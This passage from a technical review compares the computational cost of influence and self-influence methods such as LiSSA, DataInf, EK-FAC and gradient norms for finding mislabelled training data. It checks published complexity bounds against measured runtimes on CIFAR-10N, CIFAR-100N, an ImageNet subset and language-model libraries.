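In the second case, DataInf's approximation is hardly worth using. The same inner products, arranged in an n-by-n table, are enough to apply the exact inverse of G + λI, where G is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ. Inverting the one n-by-n matrix this requires takes about 13 seconds at the assumed speed, and the table alone takes up 10 gigabytes. Self-DataInf may also rank examples much as the simpler score gᵢᵀgᵢ does. DataInf's curvature corrections total less than 1 over all directions, so when the gradients spread over many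 directions, the subtracted term is small and the ranking changes little.

### One preparation for all examples

The n solves are a problem only for methods that must start again for each vector. A program that has already inverted the Hessian can reuse the inverse, which takes p² operations per example. For the last layer of a ten-class network, scoring 50,000 examples this way takes about 1.3 × 10¹² operations, the same as forming the Hessian. Jung and colleagues restrict the inverse Hessian to the last layer for this reason.

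For larger layers, an eigenbasis makes the reuse affordable. Let qⱼ be the eigenvectors of the curvature matrix and cⱼ the curvatures along them. The score is then

self-influence(i) = sum over j of (qⱼᵀgᵢ)² / (cⱼ + λ)

The program finds the gradient's coordinates along the eigenvectors, squares them, divides each square by the damped curvature along that eigenvector, and adds the results. The eigenvectors and curvatures are the same for every example.

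EK-FAC provides such a basis for each layer. The program rotates the gradient, as it would to apply the inverse, but doesn't have to rotate it back. If the layer has one position per example, the gradient is δaᵀ, and rotating δ and a separately takes N_o² + N_i² operations instead of p(N_i + N_o). For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that is 2 million operations instead of 2 billion. Combining the squared coordinates with the table of curvatures takes about another million. Scoring 50,000 examples therefore takes 1.5 × 10¹¹ operations, about as many as collecting the curvature.

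With Arnoldi iteration, self-influence takes O(dp) operations per example, d times as many as validation-based scoring. Schioppa and colleagues compared Arnoldi iteration with LiSSA on an MNIST network with 800,000 parameters, using a tenth of the data. Self-influence took 4,900 seconds with LiSSA, using only ten iterations per example. With Arnoldi iteration, it took 0.2 seconds for 10 directions and 1.9 seconds for 100.

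LiSSA is reported to be about 10,000 times slower than scoring with Arnoldi iteration, but that figure leaves out the 353 seconds Arnoldi iteration took to find the directions used for scoring. Including this preparation, LiSSA is about 14 times slower. The ratio would be higher for a larger dataset, because preparation time doesn't grow with the number of examples. On a translation model, preparation took 139 minutes, and scoring then ran at 2.2 million sentence pairs per hour on a 16-core tensor processor. At that rate, scoring 100 million pairs would take about 45 hours, so preparation would be about 5% of the total time.

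If every curvature is positive, truncation can only lower a self-influence score, because every omitted term is positive too. It lowers scores most for examples whose gradients lie in flat directions. Negative curvatures would subtract from the sum. When a vision transformer that Schioppa and colleagues fine-tuned settled at a saddle point, they kept only the directions with positive curvature.

GEX avoids both the solves and the eigenvectors. Its score multiplies the changes in two examples' losses and averages the product across k copies of the model. For self-influence, the two examples are the same, so the score is the average squared change in that example's loss. This takes (k + 1)n forward passes. If the copies were ideal random draws and the losses changed linearly, 32 copies would give each score a typical error of 25%.

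### The squared gradient norm

If the identity replaces the inverse Hessian, self-influence is gᵢᵀgᵢ, the squared length of the gradient. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023) uses TracIn self-influence in this form. At a single checkpoint, ranking examples by this score is the same as ranking them by gradient L2 norm, because squaring doesn't change the order of non-negative numbers. Self-TracIn, as Yang and colleagues define it, uses only the last checkpoint, so it is the same method as the L2 detector in Chhabra and colleagues' outlier gradient analysis if both use the same layers. The rankings can differ when TracIn sums over several checkpoints, because an example can have a large gradient at one and a small gradient at another.

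The norm also takes less computation than an inner product with a reference gradient. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, showed that the last-layer shortcut of multiplying the norms of δ and a works for any linear layer with one position per example:

‖δaᵀ‖² = ‖δ‖² ‖a‖²

Suppose the last layer of a three-class network receives the features a = (1, 2, 2) and the network predicts probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the label is the third class, then δ = (0.7, 0.2, −0.9). The squared norms are 9 and 1.34, so the score is 12.06. Forming the gradient gives the same answer with more work:

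| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 2 again | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.41 |
| Class 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Class 3 | −0.9 | −1.8 | −1.8 | 7.29 |

If the label were the first class, which the network predicts, δ would be (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the score would be only 1.26. Once a network has memorised the wrong label and gives it a probability of 0.99, the score falls to about 0.001.

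An ordinary backward pass over a batch already produces δ for every example at every layer. The only extra work is squaring and adding N_i + N_o numbers per layer, or 2,000 instead of a million for the 1,000-by-1,000 layer. Goodfellow compares this with running backpropagation separately for each example, which takes about as many operations as the batch but is much slower in practice because it doesn't use the hardware's parallelism. The shortcut assumes that examples in a batch don't affect one another, so a network with batch normalisation, such as ResNet-34, has to run in evaluation mode.

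The next table applies these counts to the 1,000-by-1,000 layer with 50,000 examples and one position per example. It leaves out the passes that compute δ and a, and the preparation for EK-FAC and Arnoldi iteration, which is the same for both kinds of score.

| Method | Validation-based influence | Self-influence | Formula for self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, 15,000 products per solve | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10¹⁴ | nJbp |
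| DataInf | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10¹² | n²(N_i + N_o)/2 |
| Arnoldi iteration, 100 directions | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹² | ndp |
| EK-FAC | 5.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | n(N_i² + N_o² + p) |
| Identity | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 10⁸ | n(N_i + N_o) |

### Layers applied at many positions

In convolutional layers and language models, the gradient is a sum of products δₜaₜᵀ over T positions, where aₜ is the layer's input and δₜ is its output error at position t. Multiplying two norms no longer gives the gradient's norm. For instance, if a layer receives the same input at two positions with opposite output errors, the two products cancel and the gradient is zero, even though neither product is zero.

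The exact squared norm has to include every pair of positions:

‖gᵢ‖² = sum over t and u of (aₜ·aᵤ)(δₜ·δᵤ)

*Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) describes this extension, which builds two T-by-T tables per example and so takes O(T²) memory. The extension takes about T²(N_i + N_o) multiplications, compared with TN_iN_o for forming the gradient, so it saves multiplications only if T is less than N_iN_o/(N_i + N_o).

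In a ResNet-34 adapted to 32-by-32 images, the shortcut takes fewer multiplications than forming the gradient in some layers and more in others. Each of the last convolutional layers has 16 positions, 4,608 inputs and 512 outputs. For these layers, the shortcut takes 1.3 million multiplications per example and forming the gradient takes 38 million. For an early layer with 1,024 positions, 576 inputs and 64 outputs, forming the gradient also takes 38 million, but the shortcut takes 670 million. The best program would therefore choose a method for each layer. The library from Liu and colleagues does this for language models. It uses an estimate of the operation count to choose between factors and full gradients, and the choice doesn't change the scores.

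Long inputs can make even Hessian-free self-influence slow to compute. Bejan and colleagues found TracIn self-influence over all layers too slow to evaluate for their language models, one of which was built for long documents, so they computed it for the first or last layers only.

For image classifiers, the last layer has one position and may be enough. *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018) argues that the final layer captures most of the variation in gradient norm between examples, so the norm of δ at that layer can stand in for the norm of the whole gradient. On other tasks, using only the last layers can be less accurate. When Schioppa and colleagues looked for corrupted sentence pairs using ten Arnoldi directions, restricting the gradients to the last three decoder layers lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.82.

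If the score uses only the last layer's δ, it depends almost entirely on q, the probability the network gives to the example's label. For ten classes, the norm of δ is between 1.05 and 1.41 times 1 − q. Ranking by this score is therefore close to ranking by loss, which is −log q and takes one forward pass. In Li and colleagues' tests of a small vision transformer on five noisy versions of CIFAR-10, the final model's loss and self-influence had AUCs within 0.023 of each other, and the loss did better on four of the five.

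## Published bounds and timings on image data with noisy labels

Chhabra and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both report operation bounds and running times for the methods they compare, so readers can check how well the bounds predict time in practice. The two groups, which both included Jian Chen and Hongfu Liu, used nearly identical set-ups. Each fine-tuned a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10N or CIFAR-100N, with the same batch size, learning rate and weight decay. Even so, they disagree on which methods are slow. On CIFAR-10N, LiSSA took six times as long as DataInf in the first study, but a third less time than DataInf in the second.

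### The printed bounds and the derived ones

The last column of the table gives the bounds derived in the sections that analyse cost, for one layer and one summed reference gradient. In the first EK-FAC entry, m and o are the numbers of inputs and outputs.

| Method | Chhabra and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inversion | nv³ | np³ | np² + p³ |
| LiSSA | nvp | np | (n + v + Jb)p |
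| DataInf | nvp | np | (n + v)p |
| EK-FAC | m²o + p²o | np² | n(N_i² + N_o² + p) + N_i³ + N_o³ + p(N_i + N_o) |
| Inner product or TracIn | nvp | npk | k(n + v)p |
| Self-LiSSA | np | np | nJbp |
| Self-DataInf | np | – | n²(N_i + N_o) |
| Self-TracIn | – | npk | kn(N_i + N_o) |
| Outlier gradient analysis | np | – | np |

The bound of O(nv³) for exact inversion can't be right, because it doesn't include the number of parameters, p. The v is probably a slip for p, which would make the intended bound in both papers O(np³). That bound is valid but very loose, because it allows for a separate inversion for every training example when one inversion is enough for all of them. For the 5,120 last-layer parameters of a ten-class ResNet-34, np³ is 6.7 × 10¹⁵ operations, about 4,600 times as many as forming and inverting the Hessian once.

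The looseness matters because neither group ran exact inversion on the CIFAR data. Chhabra and colleagues call exact inversion intractable for large datasets, but the operation count suggests that for the last layer it would take a fraction of a second with ten classes and about half a minute with a hundred. They measured 24 and 115 seconds for LiSSA. Even if exact inversion ran ten times slower than the count suggests, it would have been practical for ten classes. Including it would have shown how much of LiSSA's detection error comes from its approximate inverse and how much from the influence formula itself.

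Only one of the tables includes v, the number of reference examples. The O(nvp) bound assumes a separate score for every pair of training and reference examples, while the O(np) bound assumes that the program has already summed the reference gradients, which is enough for finding wrong labels. For LiSSA, O(np) omits the solver's Jbp operations, which can exceed np if the damping is low.

Chhabra and colleagues probably summed the gradients too, despite their bound. They computed influence on the training set only, so v equals n, and scoring every pair on CIFAR-10N would take 1.3 × 10¹³ multiplications. At the assumed 10¹³ per second, that would take 1.3 seconds, and CIFAR-100N would take 13 seconds. Their inner-product score, Gradient Tracing, was faster, taking 0.30 seconds on CIFAR-10N and 5.45 seconds on CIFAR-100N.

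Both EK-FAC bounds are far too high for a last layer. The entry m²o + p²o resembles the derived operation count for applying the inverse to one gradient, N_i²N_o + N_iN_o², with the second term miscopied. For 512 inputs and 100 outputs, the derived formula gives 3.1 × 10⁷ operations and the printed one gives 2.6 × 10¹¹. The printed formula also has no n, so it omits the operations needed to collect curvature from the training examples and score them. An early draft by Chhabra and colleagues lists the same formula in a row labelled as a self-influence method, which suggests that they were unsure how to classify it. They did not time EK-FAC.

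The bound of O(np²) in the later study is the time needed to form the full Hessian, which EK-FAC avoids doing. It is still a valid upper limit, because N_i² and N_o² can't exceed p², but it suggests that EK-FAC's time should rise with the square of the layer's size, and the timings below contradict this. Yang and colleagues also say that every method except exact inversion is linear in the number of training examples, n. In their table, exact inversion is also linear in n and differs from the other methods in the power of p.

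### Which layers the times cover

None of these bounds can be compared with a measured time until p is known. Chhabra and colleagues say that they took gradients from the last layer in most cases, and the 51,200 columns of their CIFAR-100N table are consistent with this. They say this only about their own method, but presumably they used the same gradients for the others.

Yang and colleagues don't say which layers they used, but their times strongly suggest the last layer. The time for an inner product rose from 0.03 seconds on CIFAR-10N to 0.28 seconds on CIFAR-100N, about the tenfold increase expected for a last layer. With the whole network, the time would have been almost the same, because going from ten classes to a hundred adds only 46,080 parameters (0.2%) to a ResNet-34's roughly 21 million. Storing the whole network's gradients would also take 4.2 terabytes, which no graphics card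 could read in 0.03 seconds.

So p is almost certainly 5,120 for CIFAR-10N and 51,200 for CIFAR-100N in both studies. None of these times shows how long a method would take on all the parameters of a ResNet-34.

### The running times

Chhabra and colleagues used an Nvidia Tesla V100 with 32 gigabytes of memory, and Yang and colleagues used GeForce RTX 4090 cards with 24 gigabytes. All times in the table are in seconds. For CIFAR-10N, the V100 figures are for the "aggregate" labels, and the label set for the RTX 4090 figures is unspecified.

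| Method | V100, CIFAR-10N | V100, CIFAR-100N | Growth | RTX 4090, CIFAR-10N | RTX 4090, CIFAR-100N | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | 23.75 | 115.19 | 4.9× | 7.67 | 34.59 | 4.5× |
| DataInf | 3.89 | 15.22 | 3.9× | 11.50 | 45.29 | 3.9× |
| EK-FAC | – | – | – | 22.54 | 192.58 | 8.5× |
| TDA | – | – | – | 23.98 | 193.79 | 8.1× |
| Inner product | 0.30 | 5.45 | 18× | 0.03 | 0.28 | 9.3× |
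| Self-LiSSA | 30.44 | 94.93 | 3.1× | 14.57 | 54.39 | 3.7× |
| Self-DataInf | 5.29 | 12.10 | 2.3× | – | – | – |
| Self-TracIn | – | – | – | 0.15 | 1.41 | 9.4× |
| Gradient L1 norm | 0.54 | 10.30 | 19× | – | – | – |
| Gradient L2 norm | 0.55 | 8.99 | 16× | – | – | – |
| Isolation Forest | 2.09 | 8.46 | 4.0× | – | – | – |

TDA is a method that divides training into segments and applies EK-FAC to each. Yang and colleagues give it a bound of O(np²k).

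The difference in hardware can't explain why the order of LiSSA and DataInf by speed reverses. LiSSA took about a third as long on the RTX 4090 as on the V100, while DataInf took about three times as long, and both ratios are nearly the same on the two datasets. A faster processor should speed up both methods, so the programs or their settings must differ. Chhabra and colleagues adapted the program that Kwon and colleagues released with DataInf. Yang and colleagues published their own code but don't say where their versions of LiSSA and DataInf came from.

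The number of LiSSA iterations may explain the difference in timings, but neither group reports it alongside the times. Kwon and colleagues used ten in their experiments. If the adapted program kept that setting and went through all the stored gradients in every iteration, LiSSA would take about 21np multiplications and DataInf about 4np, a ratio of about 5, which is reasonably close to the measured 6. A different setting in the second study could easily make LiSSA the faster method. Both papers give the two methods the same bound, so the bounds can't be used to choose between them.

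Neither group gives error bars for its times, but some of the measurements can be treated as repeats. CIFAR-10N has three label sets for the same 50,000 images, and changing the labels doesn't change the amount of arithmetic. On the V100, LiSSA took between 23.25 and 23.75 seconds on the three sets, and DataInf between 3.89 and 4.01. The shortest times varied more in relative terms. The inner product took between 0.30 and 0.39 seconds and the L2 norm between 0.55 and 0.80, so a gap of a quarter of a second between fast methods is weak evidence that one is faster. Yang and colleagues also timed their methods on Animal-10N, which has 50,000 training photographs of animals in ten classes. Since n and p are the same as for CIFAR-10N, the times should agree, and those for LiSSA, DataInf, EK-FAC, TDA and Self-LiSSA agree to within about 6%.

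Chhabra and colleagues describe their outlier methods as orders of magnitude faster than every other method except Gradient Tracing. This holds only against LiSSA and Self-LiSSA, and on CIFAR-100N the gap is closer to one order of magnitude. On CIFAR-10N, the L1 norm was 44 times as fast as LiSSA but only 7 times as fast as DataInf. On CIFAR-100N, it was only 1.5 times as fast as DataInf, and Self-DataInf took only 17% longer than the L1 norm.

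### A tenfold increase in parameters

CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N have the same number of training images (n), but the last layer has ten times as many parameters (p) for CIFAR-100N. A method whose time is proportional to np should therefore take ten times as long on CIFAR-100N, and one whose time is proportional to np² should take a hundred times as long.

The running times of LiSSA and DataInf grew by factors of only 3.9 to 4.9 in both studies, although the hardware differed and the programs probably did too. Part of their time therefore seems not to depend on p. If each time is a fixed part plus a part proportional to p, the fixed part for LiSSA on CIFAR-10N is 4.7 of 7.67 seconds on the RTX 4090 and 13.6 of 23.75 seconds on the V100. For DataInf, it is 7.7 of 11.50 seconds on the RTX 4090 and 2.6 of 3.89 seconds on the V100. These are rough estimates, because two measurements can't show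 whether the relationship is linear, but a program that handles examples one by one, with some overhead for each, would produce this pattern.

EK-FAC's time grew 8.5-fold, from 22.54 seconds to a little over three minutes. Under the printed O(np²) bound, it should have grown to about 38 minutes. The derived bound underestimates the growth. Its operation count rises by only a factor of 1.2, because most of it comes from the layer's 512 inputs, which don't change with the number of classes. The program may have rotated each full gradient instead of rotating the vectors δ and a separately. Rotating full gradients takes np(N_i + N_o) operations. This count grows 11.7-fold, and a small fixed overhead would bring the growth in time down to about 8.5-fold. The measured time was closer to proportional to p than to p².

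The inner product's running time fits its bound well on the RTX 4090, where it grew 9.3-fold. Because 0.03 seconds is a rounded figure, the true factor could be from 8 to 11. On the V100, the inner product's time grew 18-fold, and the times for the two gradient norms grew 16-fold and 19-fold. All three grew faster than O(np) allows if the constant factor stays the same. The gradient table grew from 1 to 10 gigabytes, and handling the larger table probably slowed the program.

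Isolation Forest's own operation count doesn't depend on p, so the extra 6.4 seconds on CIFAR-100N must come from something else, most likely the sparse random projection that Chhabra and colleagues apply to the CIFAR-100N gradients, or the work of moving the larger table. Isolation Forest was the slowest of their three detectors on CIFAR-10N but the fastest on CIFAR-100N, so extrapolating from the CIFAR-10N timings would have picked the wrong detector for CIFAR-100N.

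The operation counts are also poor predictors of the absolute times. DataInf needs about 10⁹ multiplications on CIFAR-10N, which would take a tenth of a millisecond at 10¹³ per second. The two measured times are roughly 40,000 and 110,000 times as long. For EK-FAC, the measured time is about 17,000 times the estimate. When the constant factors are this large and differ this much between methods, a bound can rule out a method that is far too slow, but it can't rank the rest.

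### The time to compute the gradients

All the RTX 4090 times exclude computing the gradients, which Yang and colleagues treat as a by-product of training. This is doubtful even for someone who has just trained the model. Influence scores need each example's gradient at the final parameters, but ordinary training produces only the average gradient of each batch, at parameters that the next step changes. Computing the scores therefore normally requires an extra pass over the data.

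Adding the 61 and 4 seconds that Yang and colleagues report for the gradients on CIFAR-10N changes the comparison completely:

| Method | Printed time (seconds) | With gradients (seconds) | Relative to the inner product, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 0.03 | 65.0 | 1 and 1 |
| LiSSA | 7.67 | 72.7 | 256 and 1.12 |
| DataInf | 11.50 | 76.5 | 383 and 1.18 |
| EK-FAC | 22.54 | 87.5 | 751 and 1.35 |

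Yang and colleagues report that the inner product is over 100 times as fast as LiSSA, DataInf, EK-FAC and Self-LiSSA, and over 800 times as fast as EK-FAC on Animal-10N. Those ratios are correct for scoring alone. A user who must also compute both sets of gradients would save 11% of the total time by choosing the inner product over LiSSA, and 26% by choosing it over EK-FAC.

It is not entirely clear what the two gradient times measure. As worded, the summed reference gradient takes 61 seconds and the training gradients take 4 seconds. One would expect the opposite, because a reference set is usually smaller than a training set of 50,000 images, and a summed gradient needs only ordinary batched passes. The two numbers may have been swapped, or the 4 seconds may cover only part of the training set. The 4 seconds can't be the time per example, since 50,000 examples would then take more than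 two days.

Swapping the numbers doesn't change the totals in the table, but it greatly changes those for self-influence, which needs no reference gradient. Self-TracIn would take about 4 seconds if the wording is right and about 61 if the numbers are swapped. Self-LiSSA would take about 19 and 76 seconds, respectively.

It is also unclear whether the 65 seconds cover gradients for the whole network. If they do, most of that work was unnecessary for a last-layer score, because a forward pass already gives δ and a. A ResNet-34 adapted to 32-by-32 images takes about 1.2 billion multiplications per image in a forward pass, so 50,000 images would take around six seconds at the assumed speed. With six seconds of preparation, LiSSA would take 2.3 times as long as the inner product and EK-FAC 4.7 times. The inner product's speed advantage at this scale is therefore probably between 10% and a factor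 of five, depending on the method and how efficiently the program computes gradients.

Chhabra and colleagues don't say whether their times include computing the gradients, but the shortest ones can't. Their inner product took 0.30 seconds on CIFAR-10N, less time than a V100 needs to run 50,000 images through such a network even once. The L1 norm's 44-fold speed advantage over LiSSA would also shrink if the times included the gradients.

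For ensembles, omitting the time spent computing gradients reverses the order of the methods. Yang and colleagues set k, the number of checkpoints or copies, to 1 in their timing table, so TracIn, GEX and IP Ensemble are all listed at 0.03 seconds. With gradients for all five copies, the IP Ensemble from their accuracy experiments would take about 325 seconds if the copies run one after another, nearly four times as long as EK-FAC with a single model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that computing the gradients for IP Ensemble may take longer, and they point out that separate processors could work on the copies in parallel, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the amount of computation.

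They also argue that the extra time for an ensemble is insignificant on a logarithmic scale, citing the similar times of EK-FAC and TDA. But k is also 1 for TDA in the table, so comparing 22.54 with 23.98 seconds can't show how a larger ensemble affects the time.

### Whether the self-influence times reflect separate solves

Both papers give a bound of O(np) for Self-LiSSA, which is formally correct if the number of iterations J and the batch size b are treated as constants, but the product Jb can be in the thousands.

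Self-LiSSA's times are too short for it to have repeated the ordinary LiSSA calculation 50,000 times. On CIFAR-100N, Self-LiSSA took 95 seconds on the V100, less than the 115 seconds for a single run of LiSSA.

A program could still perform separate solves by keeping a table with one vector per example and applying each randomly drawn batch to the whole table at once. For the last layer on CIFAR-10N, 15,000 single-example steps would take about 8 × 10¹² multiplications, or less than a second at the assumed speed. On CIFAR-100N they would take about eight seconds. The amount of arithmetic therefore doesn't rule out 50,000 proper solves within the published times, at least for a last layer. On CIFAR-100N, however, the table would need another 10 gigabytes on top of the gradients, leaving little room on a 24-gigabyte card. Neither group describes such a program.

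A simpler possibility is that the programs ran very few iterations for each example. A LiSSA recursion that starts from gᵢ and stops early stays close to gᵢ in the flatter directions, so the score may differ little from the squared gradient norm, which takes far less time to compute. The programs may instead have solved once for a summed gradient and used the result for every example, but that would measure influence on the total training loss, not self-influence. Without the iteration counts and a description of the implementation, the Self-LiSSA times are poor evidence of how long it takes to compute self-influence accurately.

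The Self-DataInf times are easier to believe. With full last-layer gradients, the 1.25 billion inner products in the direct formula take about 0.6 seconds on CIFAR-10N and 6 seconds on CIFAR-100N at the assumed speed. Chhabra and colleagues measured 5.29 and 12.10 seconds, which is long enough for the complete calculation. The O(np) bound they give for Self-DataInf is still wrong for direct evaluation, because doubling the number of training examples quadruples the number of pairs. Their timings can't be used to check this scaling, since n was 50,000 in every test.

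### The ImageNet subset

Chhabra and colleagues extended the comparison to a thousand ImageNet classes. They took 50 images from each class, 50,000 in all, changed the labels of 20 per class, and trained a ResNet-18 for ten epochs. If they again used the last layer, p is 512,000, ten times as large as for CIFAR-100N and a hundred times as large as for CIFAR-10N.

| Method | ImageNet subset (seconds) | Growth from CIFAR-100N | Growth from CIFAR-10N |
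|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 23.51 | 4.3× | 78× |
| Gradient L2 norm | 44.68 | 5.0× | 81× |
| Gradient L1 norm | 44.81 | 4.4× | 83× |
| Isolation Forest | 103.5 | 12× | 50× |
| DataInf | 182.3 | 12× | 47× |

With the second tenfold increase, the running times of the inner product and the norms grew about fourfold or fivefold, after growing 16-fold to 19-fold with the first. DataInf's running time grew twelvefold, after growing fourfold. Over the full hundredfold range, every method's running time grew by a factor of between 47 and 83. A bound that is linear in p therefore predicts growth fairly well over a wide range, although for every method it was wrong by a factor of between 2 and 2.6 on one of the two steps. The change of network should matter little here, because the last layer of a ResNet-18 also has 512 inputs.

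A full table of last-layer gradients for this subset would take 102 gigabytes, over three times the memory of the V100, so the program must have compressed the gradients, processed them in pieces, or stored them outside the graphics card. Chhabra and colleagues say they used random projection when the gradients had too many dimensions, but they don't say which of these options they used for each ImageNet timing. The gradient norms can be computed without the full table, from the vectors δ and a alone. These have 1,512 numbers per image between them, so storing them for all 50,000 images takes about 300 megabytes.

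In the early draft by Chhabra and colleagues, the inner product took 0.000668 seconds on the ImageNet subset. The published time is about 35,000 times as long, though the other times did not change. The draft's time could not have been long enough for the full last-layer gradients, because multiplying 50,000 of them by a reference gradient takes 2.6 × 10¹⁰ multiplications, or 2.6 milliseconds at the assumed speed, before counting the time to read them. Perhaps the timer stopped before the graphics processor had finished.

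The draft had no inner-product row in its CIFAR table either, and it described outlier gradient analysis as orders of magnitude faster than the other baselines. The published paper adds the row and describes Gradient Tracing as faster than outlier gradient analysis. This is a good reason to check any very short time against the minimum arithmetic the method needs.

### Methods that ran out of memory

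The first study includes no running times for TRAK or GEX. Chhabra and colleagues ran both methods on CIFAR-10N, but on CIFAR-100N they ran out of memory with the same set-up as the other methods. Chhabra and colleagues considered this a shortcoming of the methods and left both out of the remaining experiments.

The derived memory requirements don't support such a general conclusion. With 4,096 projected dimensions, TRAK's table for 50,000 images needs 0.8 gigabytes regardless of the number of classes. A stored random matrix for the last layer adds about another 0.8 gigabytes on CIFAR-100N, and the total fits easily on a 32-gigabyte card. If TRAK had used the gradients of the whole network, a stored random matrix would need about 350 gigabytes, and the program would have failed on CIFAR-10N too.

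GEX as Kim and colleagues designed it needs even less memory for its scores because it uses losses instead of per-example gradients. The loss changes for 50,000 images and 32 copies of the model take 6.4 megabytes. For a ResNet-34, the copies take about 2.7 gigabytes, but a program can load them one at a time.

The table of last-layer gradients does grow tenfold from CIFAR-10N to CIFAR-100N. It takes up 10 gigabytes on CIFAR-100N, so a 32-gigabyte card can't hold four such tables. A program that kept tables for several models, or made temporary copies of one, would run on CIFAR-10N and fail on CIFAR-100N. This is a guess about what happened, but it fits the pattern better than the memory needs of either method do.

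Yang and colleagues report results for GEX on CIFAR-100N using cards with 24 gigabytes of memory. Their version of GEX differs from the original, so this is weaker evidence than it seems, but it does show that an ensemble score for this dataset can fit on a smaller card. A program can avoid storing a full table by processing the images in batches, adding each model's contribution to a running score and then discarding the gradients.

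## Systems measurements of why runtimes depart from bounds

On CIFAR-10N, two groups' times for DataInf differed by a factor of three, and both were tens of thousands of times longer than expected from the operation count. Measurements from 2026, mostly on language models, help to explain such gaps. A program may perform more operations than necessary, for example by forming a large matrix it could have avoided or passing over the data twice when once would do. The same operations may also take longer because the graphics processor has to wait for a disk. A bound such as O(np) doesn't account for either problem because it leaves out constant factors and hardware.

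### Materialised and factorised gradients

For a layer with N_i inputs and N_o outputs that the model applies at T positions, an example's gradient is the sum of T products δₜaₜᵀ. Liu and colleagues call this sum, written out as an N_o-by-N_i matrix, the materialised gradient. The factorised gradient is the set of vectors aₜ and δₜ before any multiplication. Both are exact, and their library, dattri-LLM, can compute inner products from either. Comparing every example in a batch of B₁ with every example in a batch of B₂ takes on the order of:

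- B₁B₂T²(N_i + N_o) operations with factorised gradients, because each pair of examples involves every pair of positions
- (B₁ + B₂)TN_iN_o + B₁B₂N_iN_o operations with materialised gradients, where the first term forms the matrices and the second compares them

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and texts of 512 tokens, the formulas give:

| | Factorised | Materialised |
|---|---|---|
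| Operations for one pair of examples | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Operations for two batches of 32 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 5.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Memory for the 64 gradients, at four bytes per number | 1.1 gigabytes | 4.3 gigabytes |

For one pair, factorised gradients take an eighth as many operations as materialised gradients. For batches of eight, the operation counts are almost equal. With two batches of 32, each gradient matrix is formed once and used in 32 comparisons, so materialised gradients take about a quarter as many operations as factorised ones, but four times the memory.

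Projection can reverse the memory comparison. If a program first projects each aₜ and δₜ down to 64 numbers, the factors of a 512-token text contain 65,536 numbers, while the materialised gradient contains 4,096.

A search for wrong labels usually uses one summed reference gradient, which is best computed explicitly as a matrix U. The inner product of an example's gradient with U is the sum of δₜᵀUaₜ over the positions t. For the layer above, this takes about 9 × 10⁹ operations, however many reference examples went into U. Comparing the example with 1,000 separate reference examples through their factors would take 2 × 10¹² operations.

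For each layer, dattri-LLM either materialises or uses factors, whichever takes fewer operations. Liu and colleagues tested this approach on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, using batches of eight and a single query (the example whose influences the program computes). Always materialising took 16–50% longer than choosing by count for texts of 32 to 512 tokens, and always using factors took about 17% longer at 2,048 tokens. The times differ much less than the operation counts because every version also has to run the model forwards and backwards. In a 1,024-by-1,024 layer with 32 tokens, for example, materialising takes over 16 times as many operations as using factors.

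That backward pass also does some avoidable work. For each linear layer, it normally does two multiplications of the same size. One gives the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs, which the earlier layers need, and the other gives the batch's weight gradient, which only training needs. Computing the weight gradient adds about 50% to the layer's other forward and backward arithmetic, but in Liu and colleagues' tests, programs that computed it took only 7–19% longer than those that skipped it.

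### A comparison of four libraries

Liu and colleagues compared dattri-LLM with three other libraries. LogIX is Choe and colleagues' implementation of LoGra, Kronfluence computes K-FAC and EK-FAC scores, and Bergson (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) can store gradients on disk and spread its work over several machines.

Liu and colleagues tested Qwen language models with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters. Each run used four Nvidia H200 cards with 141 gigabytes of memory each, and scored 512 training texts of 512 tokens against one query, or four queries for the two largest models. For each library, they tried batch sizes in powers of two and used the largest that worked. After two warm-up steps, they timed everything from capturing the gradients to scoring, but not loading the model or the data.

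On average, dattri-LLM processed 3.2 times as many texts per second as the fastest competing library. These are the results for the model with 3 billion parameters, with memory measured separately at a batch size of one:

| Library | Inner product (texts per second) | K-FAC (texts per second) | EK-FAC (texts per second) | Inner product (gigabytes) | EK-FAC (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | 186 | 120 | 116 | 8.7 | 12.9 |
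| LogIX | 34.8 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 8.6 | 8.2 |
| Kronfluence | 64.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 73.7 |
| Bergson | 43.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 8.5 | 90.8 |

For EK-FAC, dattri-LLM used less than a fifth of Kronfluence's memory and about a seventh of Bergson's. LogIX used even less memory, but it keeps a full copy of the model on every card, so it couldn't run the models with 72 and 110 billion parameters. Only dattri-LLM ran all three methods at those sizes. At a batch size of one, the largest model used an estimated 476 gigabytes across the four cards.

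The hundredfold differences in the EK-FAC column come mostly from how much arithmetic each tool does. dattri-LLM and LogIX projected each layer's inputs and output gradients to 64 dimensions, while Kronfluence and Bergson used full-size curvature factors. The largest layers of this model have 11,008 inputs or outputs, so one of each layer's factors has 121 million entries, compared with 4,096 after projection.

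A second test, on Pythia-410M with equal batch sizes and a single A40 card, separates the effect of projection from that of code efficiency. With full-size EK-FAC, dattri-LLM took 223 seconds for 1,024 texts, Bergson took 278 and Kronfluence took 347. Projection reduced dattri-LLM's time to 58 seconds, while LogIX took 143 seconds with the same projection. The differences between libraries with the same projection setting, from 1.2-fold to 2.5-fold, are a better guide to how much time more efficient code can save.

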